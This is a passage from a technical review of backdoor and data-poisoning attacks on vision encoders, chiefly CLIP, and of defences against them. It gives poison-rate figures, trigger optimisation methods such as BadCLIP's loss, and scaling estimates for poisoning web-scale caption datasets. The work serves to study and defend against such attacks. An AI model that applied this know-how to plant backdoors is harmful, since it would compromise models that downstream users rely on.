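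Bai and colleagues tested both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on three datasets, covering objects, cars and human actions, and the attack success rate was between 99.4% and 99.9% in every case. CLIP's ResNet is therefore not immune to a strong attack. But the attacker controlled the training and optimised the trigger for each encoder, so this result is little evidence about weaker attacks, such as Huang and colleagues' fixed square in the centre of the image.

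These tests used 16 training images per class. With one per class, the attack success rate on ViT-B/16 ranged from 88% on objects to 98% on cars. Testing the ResNet with one image per class would give a more informative comparison, because the scores could differ more.

Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C^2 ATTACK*, compared four CLIP ViTs, two of Base size with different patch sizes and two of Large size with different image resolutions. The attacker chooses a concept that already appears in the images, such as "oven", as the trigger and relabels the training images in which it is strongest as the target class. The attack reached an ASR of 100% on all four encoders.

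However, the comparison of encoder sizes used "airplane" as both the trigger concept and the target class. A classifier without a backdoor would also label most pictures of aeroplanes as "airplane", so the scores can't show that size makes no difference. Hu and colleagues got an attack success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10 with unrelated concepts such as "oven" and "clock", but they didn't use those concepts to compare encoder sizes.

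### Larger models may need less poison

A clearer effect of size appears in Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. They fine-tuned ViTs of three sizes on ImageNet with a patch trigger, as a baseline for testing their defence. All three had the same patch size. Without the defence, the results were:

| Model | Clean accuracy at 1% poison | ASR at 1% poison | ASR at 10% poison |
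|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 71.2% | 0.2% | 97.9% |
| ViT-Small | 79.1% | 0.2% | 98.1% |
| ViT-Base | 81.9% | 97.0% | 97.3% |

At 1% poison, the backdoor failed completely on the two smaller models and worked almost perfectly on the largest. At 10%, model size made no difference. Better general performance can hardly explain the gap at 1%, since ViT-Base was less than 3 points more accurate than ViT-Small on clean images.

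One possible reason is that a small trigger pattern loses more of its strength in the first layer of the narrower models. A 16×16 colour patch contains 768 numbers, which ViT-Base turns into a vector of the same length, ViT-Small into one of 384 and ViT-Tiny into one of 192. Nobody has tested this explanation. Zhu and colleagues also tried only two poison rates, so the attack might have needed a rate anywhere from just over 1% to nearly 10% to work on the smaller models.

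A backdoor attack on a Base-size vision transformer does not always succeed when 1% of the training data is poisoned. Some of the ViT-B/16 models that Karayalçin and colleagues examined, trained on smaller datasets with various triggers, had attack success rates of only about 40% to 70% at that poisoning rate.

Abad and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, because they can memorise patterns from a few training images. VGG-19, which had the most neurons of their four convolutional networks, was usually the easiest to backdoor, especially at a poison rate of 0.5%. At higher poison rates, ResNet and GoogLeNet became about as easy to backdoor. As with the ViTs, the larger model seemed to need less poison but did not reach a much higher ASR.

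Their four networks differ in much more than size, though. AlexNet and VGG-19 have almost the same classifier, with three layers and 4,096 neurons in each of the two hidden layers, yet they were at opposite ends of the ranking. Abad and colleagues suspect this is related to where AlexNet applies dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, but they aren't sure.

Subramanya and colleagues found the opposite with two ResNets, which are more alike. The larger ResNet-50 had an ASR of 34.8%, compared with 41.8% for ResNet-18. Their encoders were frozen, so extra capacity could not help the network learn the trigger. Size may therefore matter mainly when the user fine-tunes the encoder, but the evidence for this is still slim because it rests largely on one experiment with three ViTs.

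### How many layers the user retrains

The theory predicts that backdoors are easier to implant when features are trainable, and a finding by Abad and colleagues seems to confirm this. They unfroze more and more of a pre-trained AlexNet and concluded that backdoors are easier to implant when a network trains from scratch than with transfer learning, where most of a pre-trained network stays frozen. However, all their main experiments used transfer learning.

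When only AlexNet's last layer was trainable, the attack success rate was close to 0%. It rose sharply when all three layers of the classifier were trainable. This shows that retraining more layers can help the attacker, but Abad and colleagues didn't test starting from random weights, which is a different condition.

Some of AlexNet's apparent resistance may reflect stricter freezing. ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet could still adjust their features a little because their batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features throughout the network, remained trainable. AlexNet has no such layers.

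Hu and colleagues varied the number of retrained layers in a 12-layer CLIP ViT. When more than six of the final layers were trainable, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%. Retraining fewer layers lowered the success rate but left clean accuracy about the same. They suggest that a few late layers have too little freedom to both learn the backdoor and extract the usual features.

This roughly fits Karayalçin and colleagues' finding that, for SSBA, the trigger began entering the class token around layer 5 or 6 of 12. SSBA is an attack that adds a faint pattern tailored to each image. Retraining more than half the network would include the layers where this happens. The match could be a coincidence, since Hu and colleagues used concepts as triggers rather than added patterns.

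A user could try to limit the risk by retraining only the last few layers, but how much this helps depends on the encoder and the trigger. Subramanya and colleagues froze the whole encoder, and the hidden-trigger attack still reached 83.9% on CaiT. Retraining more layers doesn't always improve clean accuracy. When Abad and colleagues unfroze part of AlexNet's feature extractor on Tiny ImageNet to make the backdoor work, clean accuracy fell from about 46% to 22%.

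## Poisoning the pre-training data: image-text pairs compared with other training

An attacker can backdoor a CLIP model by adding a few hundred image-caption pairs to a training set of millions. Attacks on models trained with labels or on images alone have usually poisoned a larger share of the data. But much of that difference disappears when one counts poisoned images instead of percentages, or compares attacks of the same kind, so the difference is weak evidence that CLIP's training objective makes a model learn triggers more easily.

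### How captions move the image encoder

Suppose again that the attacker's target concept is basketball, so photographs of many different things carry the trigger and a basketball caption. In the notation of the CLIP loss, the half that compares each image with all the captions pushes the image vector $u_i$ in the direction

$$v_i-\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

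where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model currently assigns to caption $j$ for image $i$. The image vector moves towards its own caption and away from the captions that the model finds most plausible. A photograph of a dog with the trigger therefore moves towards "basketball" and away from "dog".

Training can move this vector only by changing the network's weights, which also affects other images. If the new weights linked dogs to basketball, the loss would rise on every clean photograph of a dog, and later steps would undo the change. Linking the trigger to basketball doesn't raise the loss on clean images, because they don't contain the trigger. The poisoned photographs have little else in common, so each poisoned pair strengthens this link.

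Training could also reduce the loss by moving the basketball captions towards the photographs, which would leave the image encoder clean. Carlini and Terzis made this less likely by using many different captions, since moving the vectors of the triggered images is simpler than moving every caption. In a model they poisoned this way, two images with the trigger averaged a cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.1 for two ordinary images.

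### How many poisoned pairs it takes

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of 3 million captioned images from the web. Their trigger was a checkerboard patch that covered less than 1% of the image. With 300 poisoned pairs, the attack success rate in zero-shot classification was 50%.

Two papers on defences provide more figures, because the researchers first attacked an undefended model. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, introduced a defence called RoCLIP. The same team introduced SafeCLIP in *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024). The ASRs without a defence were as follows:

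| Source | Training pairs | Trigger | Poisoned pairs | Poison rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million (CC3M) | Patch | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |
| Yang and colleagues, RoCLIP | 1 million (from CC3M) | Patch | 150 | 0.015% | 78% |
| Yang and colleagues, RoCLIP | 100,000 (from CC3M) | Patch | 90 | 0.09% | 38–42% |
| Yang and colleagues, SafeCLIP | 3 million (CC3M) | Patch | 1,500 | 0.05% | 100% |
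| Yang and colleagues, SafeCLIP | 80,000 (MSCOCO) | Patch | 40 | 0.05% | 31% |
| Yang and colleagues, SafeCLIP | 3 million (CC3M) | Faint pattern over the image | 4,500 | 0.15% | 100% |
| Yang and colleagues, SafeCLIP | 3 million (CC3M) | Slight warping (WaNet) | 4,500 | 0.15% | 96% |
| Yang and colleagues, SafeCLIP | 3 million (CC3M) | Label-consistent | 4,500 | 0.15% | 58% |

The label-consistent attack is a clean-label attack, so its captions match their images. Yang and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 0.15% for this attack and the two subtler triggers because lower rates did not successfully poison CLIP.

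The number of poisoned pairs predicts the patch's ASR better than the poison rate does. In the RoCLIP experiments, 90 pairs in 100,000 worked about half as well as 150 pairs in a million, although the rate was six times as high. The number is still an imperfect predictor, since 150 pairs in the RoCLIP experiments did better than 300 in Carlini and Terzis's experiments. The studies also differ in batch size and training length. The SafeCLIP baselines trained for 48 epochs, or passes over the data, and the RoCLIP baselines for 24 to 30. According to Yang and colleagues, more training makes poisoning more likely to work.

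Model size also matters. Carlini and Terzis never managed to backdoor a CLIP model with 1 million parameters, but the attack sometimes worked with 5 million and always worked with 30 million. The effect of trigger placement depended on the number of poisoned pairs. With 75 pairs, the model learned the trigger patch only if it was always in the same corner. With more than 300, putting the patch in random places made the attack much stronger, and the trigger then worked anywhere in a test image.

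### The target concept and the quality of the data

The attack can also fail almost completely if the target concept is rare in the training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, repeated Carlini and Terzis's attack on 500,000 pairs, 500 of them poisoned, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting image encoder. The ASR was 94% for "street sign" and 96% for "ski mask", but close to 0% for two dog breeds and the lorikeet, a type of parrot.

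They attribute this to the data having too few pairs that both showed and named these animals. Training then moves the triggered images towards the word "Rottweiler", but the model has not learned to associate that word with photographs of Rottweilers. When Zhang and colleagues used half of their poisoned pairs to teach the model this association, the ASR for the three animals rose to between 57% and 89%.

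This could also explain why Carlini and Terzis found backdoors that worked in zero-shot classification but not with a linear probe. Zero-shot classification compares the image with the word itself, so the word's connection to real photographs doesn't matter. A linear probe gets its class vectors from photographs. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Noisy data can make the attack harder too. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a rare word or a short sentence as the trigger, so that a text search containing it returned pictures of boats. They trained on a million pairs from CC3M and a million from YFCC, a noisier collection of web images. Placing images of the target class among the top results more than 80% of the time took 50 to 75 poisoned pairs on CC3M and 75 to 250 on YFCC.

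Yao and colleagues suggest that noise makes it harder for the model to learn the false association. The YFCC models also learned less overall, with a clean accuracy of 11%, compared with 33% for the CC3M models. Because the trigger was in the text, the experiment does not measure the image encoder's vulnerability. Still, it contradicts the idea that noisy web data makes a model more vulnerable to triggers.

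### From 3 million pairs to 400 million

The 3-million-pair experiment poisoned 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the data. If an attacker needs the same percentage in a larger dataset, poisoning OpenAI's 400 million pairs would take 40,000 poisoned pairs. If the attacker needs only the same number of pairs, 300 would still be enough, or 0.000075% of the data.

Carlini and Terzis favour the second view. They put 300 poisoned pairs in datasets ranging from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, and the backdoor's strength hardly changed. They conclude that a larger dataset doesn't prevent the attack.

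However, their results with 75 poisoned pairs suggest that 300 may not always be enough. The backdoor stayed strong in datasets of up to a million pairs but weakened at 2 and 3 million, so it began to fail when the poisoned share was somewhere between 0.004% and 0.0075%. If the same limit applied to 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor would begin to fail between 4 and 8 million, beyond the largest dataset tested. An attack on 400 million pairs would then take 15,000 to 30,000 poisoned ones. The experiments fit this prediction as well as they fit the claim that 300 is always enough.

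In a related attack, Carlini and Terzis tried to make CLIP misclassify one particular image without a trigger. Poisoning 3 of 3 million pairs worked 40% of the time, and poisoning 15 of 15 million worked 20% of the time. If only the number of poisoned pairs mattered, 15 should have worked at least as well as 3. But the larger dataset was YFCC, so the difference may have more to do with the type of data than with its size.

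Carlini and Terzis, RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and ToxicTextCLIP all tested backdoors on at most 3 million image-text pairs. A single training run took about 100 GPU-hours on CC3M and 600 on 15 million pairs from YFCC. Any figure for 400 million pairs based on these backdoor experiments extrapolates by a factor of more than 100.

### Training on images alone

Image-only contrastive learning trains an encoder on images without labels or captions. It takes two random crops from each image, changes their colours and sharpness, and trains the encoder to give them similar vectors, while giving crops from different images different vectors. Because there are no captions to poison, the attacker has to link the trigger to the target class through the image itself.

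An early attack, SSL-Backdoor, stamps the trigger on photographs of the target class. The encoder can match two crops of such a photograph by their ordinary content, so training does little to teach it the trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack with a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes without labels. They poisoned 0.5% of the images, or 650, and trained linear classifiers for four tasks. The ASR was between 1% and 14%.

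Their own attack, CorruptEncoder, pastes an object from the target class and the trigger onto an unrelated background. If one crop contains only the object and the other contains the trigger without the object, training gives the two similar vectors. The probability of this is

$$p=\frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

where $s$ is the size of the crops and $S$ the largest possible size. $p_1$ is the probability that the first crop falls entirely within the object, and $p_2$ the probability that the second contains the whole trigger and no part of the object. Zhang and colleagues arranged the images to make $p$ as large as possible. With the same 650 poisoned images, the ASR rose to between 72% and 96%.

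The attack depends on random cropping. When Zhang and colleagues turned it off, the attack success rate on their main task fell from 90% to 2%. Clean accuracy also fell by about half, so turning off cropping isn't a practical defence.

The same paper allows a rough comparison with CLIP, because three target classes appear in both sets of experiments with the same downstream task and a linear classifier:

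| Target class | Image-only, SSL-Backdoor | Image-only, CorruptEncoder | CLIP, Carlini and Terzis's attack | CLIP, CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski mask | 14% | 84% | 96% | 97% |
| Rottweiler | 8% | 91% | 0% | 57% |
| Komondor (a dog breed) | 18% | 99% | 0% | 61% |

CLIP was more vulnerable for ski masks and less vulnerable for both dogs. Zhang and colleagues say that CLIP is easier to attack because the attacker can use both images and text, so they poisoned only 0.1% of its data. But this was 500 pairs, not far below the 650 images in the other experiment. The image-only attack also used a smaller encoder and a trigger with about six times the area, so we can't tell from the table which kind of training is more vulnerable. The table does show that the design of the attack can matter more than whether the training data includes captions. SSL-Backdoor's results alone would suggest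 that image-only training is fairly safe.

### Supervised training on ImageNet

Papers on CLIP often contrast its 0.01% poisoning rate with a rate of about 1% for supervised training. Carlini and Terzis give the 1% figure for clean-label attacks, but their own attack on CLIP pairs images with false captions, which is much closer to changing the label. They cite two papers for the 1%, one about a targeted attack on single images and the other introducing SSL-Backdoor, which attacks training without labels.

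The gap is smaller between attacks of the same kind. The label-consistent attack on CLIP, which uses true captions, reached an ASR of 58% on CC3M at a poison rate of 0.15%. That poison rate is about a seventh of the usual supervised figure, whereas the original comparison suggests a hundredth. When Turner and colleagues changed the labels, they needed only 75 images to backdoor a CIFAR-10 classifier. This was also 0.15% of the data, but fewer images than most of the attacks on CLIP used.

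Other results suggest that CLIP is more vulnerable. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three vision transformers on labelled ImageNet images, poisoning 1% of the images (roughly 12,800) backdoored only the largest. When CLIP was trained on CC3M, 1,500 poisoned pairs were enough for an ASR of 100%. But the comparison is not direct, because Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned transformers that were already trained, while the CLIP studies trained ResNet-50s from scratch.

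Several other differences stand in the way of a ranking:

- CIFAR-10 has ten classes and a sixtieth as many images as CC3M, which has no classes.
- The triggers range from a 3×3 corner pattern to a 40×40 patch of random pixels. In Carlini and Terzis's tests with 75 poisoned pairs, a 2×2 patch failed and a 4×4 patch began to work.
- For CLIP, the ASR usually refers to zero-shot classification, which has no equivalent for a supervised ImageNet encoder. The original results for SSL-Backdoor count misclassified images instead of giving a percentage.

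None of these teams ran a fair comparison, which would require training one architecture on the same photographs with the same triggers, once with class labels and once with captions.

### Access to the data and ease of learning

The claim that CLIP is easy to poison combines two ideas: an attacker can get poisoned examples into its training data more easily, and its training objective lets it learn a trigger from fewer of them.

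There is good evidence that poisoned examples are easier to slip into image-text pairs from the web than into a labelled dataset such as ImageNet. People checked ImageNet's labels, but nobody looks through hundreds of millions of web images before training. Carlini and Terzis point out that slight changes to an image or caption are enough to get past automatic filters for duplicates. Even CC3M, which *CleanCLIP* assumes to be clean, turned out to contain an accidental backdoor.

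This advantage comes from how people collect the data, so it applies to any encoder trained on unchecked web images. The hashtag-trained Instagram model in Huang and colleagues' comparison is one example, and image-only encoders often learn from web images too. Training CLIP on carefully checked data would remove much of the attacker's access without changing the training objective.

Evidence for the second idea is weaker. In the SafeCLIP experiments, a single epoch with 0.01% poison made the poisoned pairs as similar to each other as clean pairs were, so the two groups could no longer be told apart. Yang and colleagues say that supervised models need several epochs before an attack succeeds. But epochs are a poor unit of comparison here, because one epoch on a million pairs contains 20 times as many examples as one on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues also write in their earlier paper that CLIP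 has to see the poisoned pairs consistently for the attack to work.

A better argument for blaming the captions comes from SafeCLIP, which first trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on text alone. If a cat image with the trigger has a caption about planes, the image then ends up near other cat images and the caption near other captions about planes. The two become associated only when training compares images with captions. Captions therefore give the attacker a direct way to choose where the encoder places triggered images, which image-only training lacks. False labels do the same in supervised training, so this is not evidence that CLIP is more vulnerable than a supervised encoder.

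### Defences during pre-training

All the CLIP figures so far come from ordinary training, and fairly simple changes to the procedure can greatly reduce them. RoCLIP keeps a changing pool of random captions. In every second or third epoch, it pairs each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A clean photograph of a dog usually gets another caption about dogs, while a dog photograph containing the trigger rarely gets one about basketball. In training on a million pairs, this reduced the ASR from 78% to 0%.

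Much simpler changes had almost the same effect without the caption pool. On 100,000 pairs, randomly cropping, flipping, recolouring and blurring the images and slightly changing the captions cut the ASR from 42.3% to 0.33% and made the linear probes more accurate. The trigger was always in the top left corner, so cropping may often have removed it. Some of CLIP's apparent vulnerability may therefore come from training with little variation in the images. This also complicates comparisons with image-only training, which always varies its images.

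SafeCLIP is designed to keep poisoned pairs out of the image-text comparison. After training on images and text separately, it trains once on all pairs at a very low learning rate, then sorts them by the similarity between image and caption. Only the most similar pairs, about 11% of the million-pair set, initially count as safe, and the proportion of poisoned pairs among them is less than a hundredth of that in the full set. SafeCLIP applies the CLIP loss to this safe set, which grows by 1% of the data per epoch, and continues to train on the remaining images and captions separately.

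With SafeCLIP, the patch had an ASR of 0% on all four datasets in the study, and no other trigger exceeded 5%. Zero-shot accuracy was about the same as without a defence, whereas RoCLIP lowered it by almost 10 points on average when set to resist this much poison. SafeCLIP made training about 30% longer. Its main weakness is against high poison rates. At 0.5%, its initial steps could no longer separate most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones.

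Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, return to the caption pool but compare images and captions in more detail. RoCLIP compares one vector per image with one per caption. The new method, OTCCLIP, compares the vectors of individual image regions with those of individual words. For each caption in the pool, it computes

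$$\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,C_{uv}$$

plus a small term that makes the calculation faster. $C_{uv}$ is low when region $u$ and word $v$ are similar, and $T_{uv}$ is the weight of that match. The weights must add up to a fixed amount for each region and each word, so a caption can't score well by matching just one part of the image. The image gets the caption with the lowest total.

On a million pairs with 0.5% poison, the ASRs were:

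| Trigger | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 93.3% | 11.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint pattern over the image | 99.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Slight warping | 97.4% | 26.3% | 3.4% | 0% |

An epoch took 2 hours 7 minutes with OTCCLIP, compared with 1 hour 23 minutes for RoCLIP and 4 hours 11 minutes for SafeCLIP. Zhang and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it and optimised the trigger to defeat it, and the ASR was still 0% on two smaller datasets.

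Some of the baselines in this study look doubtful. Without a defence, the patch has an ASR of 31.0% on MSCOCO at a stated poison rate of 5%, the same ASR as in the SafeCLIP paper at a rate of 0.05%. The accuracy figures for undefended CLIP are also identical to those in the RoCLIP paper, where training was shorter. If Zhang and colleagues took these numbers from the earlier papers, the study can't show how vulnerability changes with the poison rate, and part of OTCCLIP's gain in accuracy could come from longer training.

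Zhang, Liu and colleagues used a defence specific to image-only training. They took both crops from nearby parts of the image, so that one crop rarely contained the object while the other contained the trigger. This reduced CorruptEncoder's attack success rate from 90% to 1%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 61% to 56%.

The CLIP defences are less effective when the trigger is in the text. On CC3M, Yao and colleagues used a trigger sentence that brought up an image of the target class as the first result 99% of the time without a defence, 91% with RoCLIP and 61% with SafeCLIP. When they added the sentence to randomly chosen captions instead of ones they had selected and rewritten, the rates fell to 64%, 58% and 20%.

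## Where poisoned images sit in the feature space

Several research teams have tried to explain backdoors by where poisoned images sit in the feature space. In CLIP, these images tend to be isolated outliers, while in encoders trained on images alone they mix with images of the target class. Much of this contrast comes from how the studies chose the poisoned images and what they counted as neighbours. Nearly all the measurements also come from encoders that had already learned a backdoor, so although they are useful for finding poisoned images, they can't show which clean encoder would be easier to attack.

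### Sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on poisoned versions of CC3M, with "banana" as the usual target. They then compared each image's vector with the other image and caption vectors in a random batch of 2,048 pairs. Let $d_k(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, with $k=16$. The simplified local outlier factor of an image $q$ is

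$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $N_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means that the space around $q$ is about as crowded as the space around its neighbours. If $q$ has to reach twice as far as they do to find 16 neighbours, it scores 2.

Poisoned images nearly always scored higher than clean ones. With a patch trigger on 0.01% of the pairs and a ResNet-50 image encoder, the AUC was 99.9%. AUC is the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%.

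Huang, Erfani and colleagues attribute the sparse neighbourhoods to the low poison rate. At 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 images contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image rarely has another one nearby. Its 16 nearest neighbours are then clean and relatively far away. When the researchers put more poisoned images in a batch, these distances fell sharply.

However, rarity can't be the whole explanation. At a poison rate of 5%, a batch contains about 100 poisoned images, more than enough for each to have 16 poisoned neighbours. Yet the plain distance $d_{16}$ separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of 100%. The poisoned images must therefore have been further from each other than clean images were from their nearest neighbours. Detection suffered only at 10%, where the AUC of SLOF fell to 63%, and raising $k$ to 256 restored it.

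Even an excellent AUC leaves many false alarms when poison is this rare. A threshold that catches 95% of the patch-poisoned images also flags 0.25% of the clean ones. Among the 2.3 million pairs that the team could still download, it would flag about 5,750 clean images and some 220 poisoned ones. Discarding clean images does little harm, however. Removing the most suspicious 10% of the data and retraining cut the patch's ASR from 100% to 0%, while clean accuracy fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. The ASR of most other attacks fell below 1%, though it remained at 9.6% for a colour-filter trigger and 15% for a combination of three triggers with different targets.

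Scanning CC3M took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, not counting the time to train the CLIP model that supplies the vectors or to train a new model on the cleaned data.

### The same triggers in a ResNet and a ViT

The experiments also allow a comparison that bears directly on the choice of encoder. Huang, Erfani and colleagues trained CLIP with both a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on the same captioned images:

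| Trigger | Poison rate | ASR, ResNet-50 | ASR, ViT-B/16 | SLOF AUC, ResNet-50 | SLOF AUC, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, true captions | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% | 97.1% | 71.5% |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% | 99.9% | 96.6% |
| Generated pattern (BLTO) | 0.1% | 98.3% | 13.2% | 99.9% | 94.4% |
| Faint picture over the image | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 88.4% |
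| Faint wave pattern (SIG) | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% | 99.7% | 97.3% |

The ResNet was easier to backdoor with four of the six triggers, often by a wide margin. For the ordinary patch with false captions, the lowest poison rate the team found to work well was 0.01% for the ResNet and 0.1% for the ViT. A general weakness of transformers that also appears in pre-training therefore can't explain CLIP's vulnerability in the visual-prompt and navigation studies. But 2.3 million pairs is very little data for a ViT, and the order could be different with 400 million. The ViT was slightly less accurate on clean images in every row, and in the BLTO row its clean accuracy was only 6.4%.

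The table also shows that isolation in the feature space is a poor measure of vulnerability. Warped images were clear outliers in the ViT, yet the backdoor worked only 12% of the time. The backdoor that used the faint picture worked almost every time, even though its images were harder for SLOF to detect.

### An accidental backdoor in CC3M

Huang, Erfani and colleagues also used an extension of SLOF to rank the images in the unpoisoned CC3M dataset. Placeholders for deleted images ranked near the top, as did similar pictures that shared one caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. These cake pictures appear 798 times, about 0.03% of the dataset. Each has hundreds of lookalikes in the whole dataset, but a random batch of 2,048 images contains fewer than one on average. The detector can therefore treat an image as isolated even when it has many near-copies.

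To test whether CLIP had learned the cake as a trigger, the team searched for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that move an image $x$ towards the cake caption when combined as

$$x'=m\odot\Delta+(1-m)\odot x$$

The mask sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, and the search penalises large masks. The resulting trigger had an ASR of 92.4% on the team's own CC3M model. The same search on a ResNet-50 CLIP from the open-source project OpenCLIP found a trigger with an ASR of 98.9%. Two control searches, with "great white shark" as the target, found triggers with ASRs of only 45.4% and 13.1%.

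The controls are not quite fair, because the cake search started from a full-image picture of a cake, while the shark searches started from random pixels. An encoder without a backdoor should also recognise a cake, just as an ordinary ImageNet classifier responds to a tennis ball. The OpenCLIP model was trained on CC12M, a larger collection, and the test doesn't show that it learned the association from the same 798 pictures. The evidence for an accidental backdoor would be stronger if the same search, starting from the same cake, failed on a model trained without those pictures.

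### Overlap with the target class in image-only encoders

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, found what looks like the opposite pattern. They trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned images with labels, and also without labels using three contrastive or closely related methods, SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo. In the main comparison, the trigger strengthened one frequency across the whole image. They added it to 1% of the training images, all from the target class, so every label was correct.

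To measure overlap, they drew 800 images from each class and 800 poisoned ones. For each of $m=1{,}000$ other clean images of the target class, they found the $k$ nearest neighbours in this sample. The entanglement ratio of a group $c$ is the average share of these neighbours that belong to it:

$$\text{ER}(c)=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|N_k(x_i)\cap c\right|$$

With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned images, and roughly the same share were from the target class. Since there were 101 groups, chance would give about 1%. In the supervised networks, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbours than images of an unrelated class.

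The training objectives may explain why poisoned images sit far from the target class in supervised networks but near it after image-only training. A supervised network only has to output the right label, so it can recognise poisoned images by the trigger alone and place them far from other images with that label. Image-only training has no label to connect the two groups, so the attack works only if poisoned images keep enough of their normal content to stay near the target class, while the trigger makes their features similar to one another.

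This would explain why a stronger trigger can make the attack fail. With MoCo, a patch 10 pixels wide had an ASR of 64%, but one 20 pixels wide had an ASR below 1%. In supervised training, larger patches kept the ASR near 100%. The displacement formula from the theory section is therefore a poor guide to image-only pre-training. Under that formula, a larger shift at a fixed poison rate helps the attacker as long as the shift is moderate.

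Overlap also makes poisoned images harder to find. When Li and colleagues isolated the 1% of training images that the model learned fastest, they caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in supervised training but 2.4% in image-only training.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The SLOF and entanglement ratio results mostly don't conflict, because the two measures capture different things. SLOF starts from a poisoned image and uses a random batch, which contains few other poisoned images. The entanglement ratio starts from a clean image of the target class and uses a sample with as many poisoned images as images of any class. A small, tight group of poisoned images next to the target class would therefore look isolated by SLOF and entangled by the entanglement ratio.

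The two studies also poisoned different kinds of images. Li and colleagues put the trigger on target-class images, which already belong near that class. Most attacks in the CLIP study put it on unrelated images with false captions. When the captions were true, poisoned images were harder to tell from clean ones. At the threshold that catches 95% of poisoned images, the ResNet-50 detector flagged 11% of clean images, compared with 0.25% when the captions were false. But true labels alone don't produce overlap, since the supervised networks kept the same kind of poisoned images separate from clean ones.

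The choice of layer and trigger probably matters less. Li and colleagues measured features from the end of the encoder, whereas the CLIP study used vectors in the space shared with text. However, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern of overlap when they cut the image-only encoder off at earlier layers. They also found it with a patch trigger and in three other convolutional networks, but they did not test a ViT.

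Studies disagree on whether poisoned images are packed more densely than clean ones. Li and colleagues found that triggered images form a much denser cluster than any clean class, so they filtered out poison by discarding the densest groups. At a poison rate of 5%, their filter caught 98.8% of the poisoned images and wrongly removed 9.8% of the clean ones. In CLIP at the same rate, poisoned images were sparser than clean ones. Their varied content may keep them spread out, but testing this would require applying both density measures to CLIP and image-only encoders trained on the same poisoned images. Until then, a filter that works for one kind of encoder could remove the wrong images for the other.

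### Near the caption or near the photographs

An attacker who wants CLIP to see a banana can move triggered images close to captions about bananas, to photographs of bananas, or to both. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP: Dual-Embedding Guided Backdoor Attack on Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, show how much this matters. Their attack is unrelated to the one by Bai and colleagues, which is also called BadCLIP. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and tested the result in two ways:

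| Attack | ASR, zero-shot | ASR, linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 96.3% | 0.18% |
| Blended picture | 97.7% | 0.05% |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 80.4% | 0.01% |
| TrojVQA (optimised patch) | 98.2% | 0.01% |
| Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP | 98.8% | 99.1% |

The linear probe learned its 1,000 classes from 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs. Ordinary triggers worked well in zero-shot classification but almost never fooled the probe, probably because they moved images closer to the banana captions than to the other captions, but not into the region of real banana photographs.

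Liang and colleagues designed their trigger to do both. Before any poisoning, they optimised a small patch on the clean CLIP to minimise

$$L=L_{\text{text}}+\lambda_1\max\left(0,\;L_{\text{near}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{far}}+\eta\right)$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ is low when triggered images match banana captions. $L_{\text{near}}$ is the distance of the triggered images from banana photographs, and $L_{\text{far}}$ is minus their distance from the original images without the trigger. The constants $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\eta$ set the balance between these terms. Fine-tuning then needed to change the encoder less, because the trigger already moved image features towards the target. The team compared the terms only in zero-shot classification, so it isn't clear which of them made the linear probe vulnerable.

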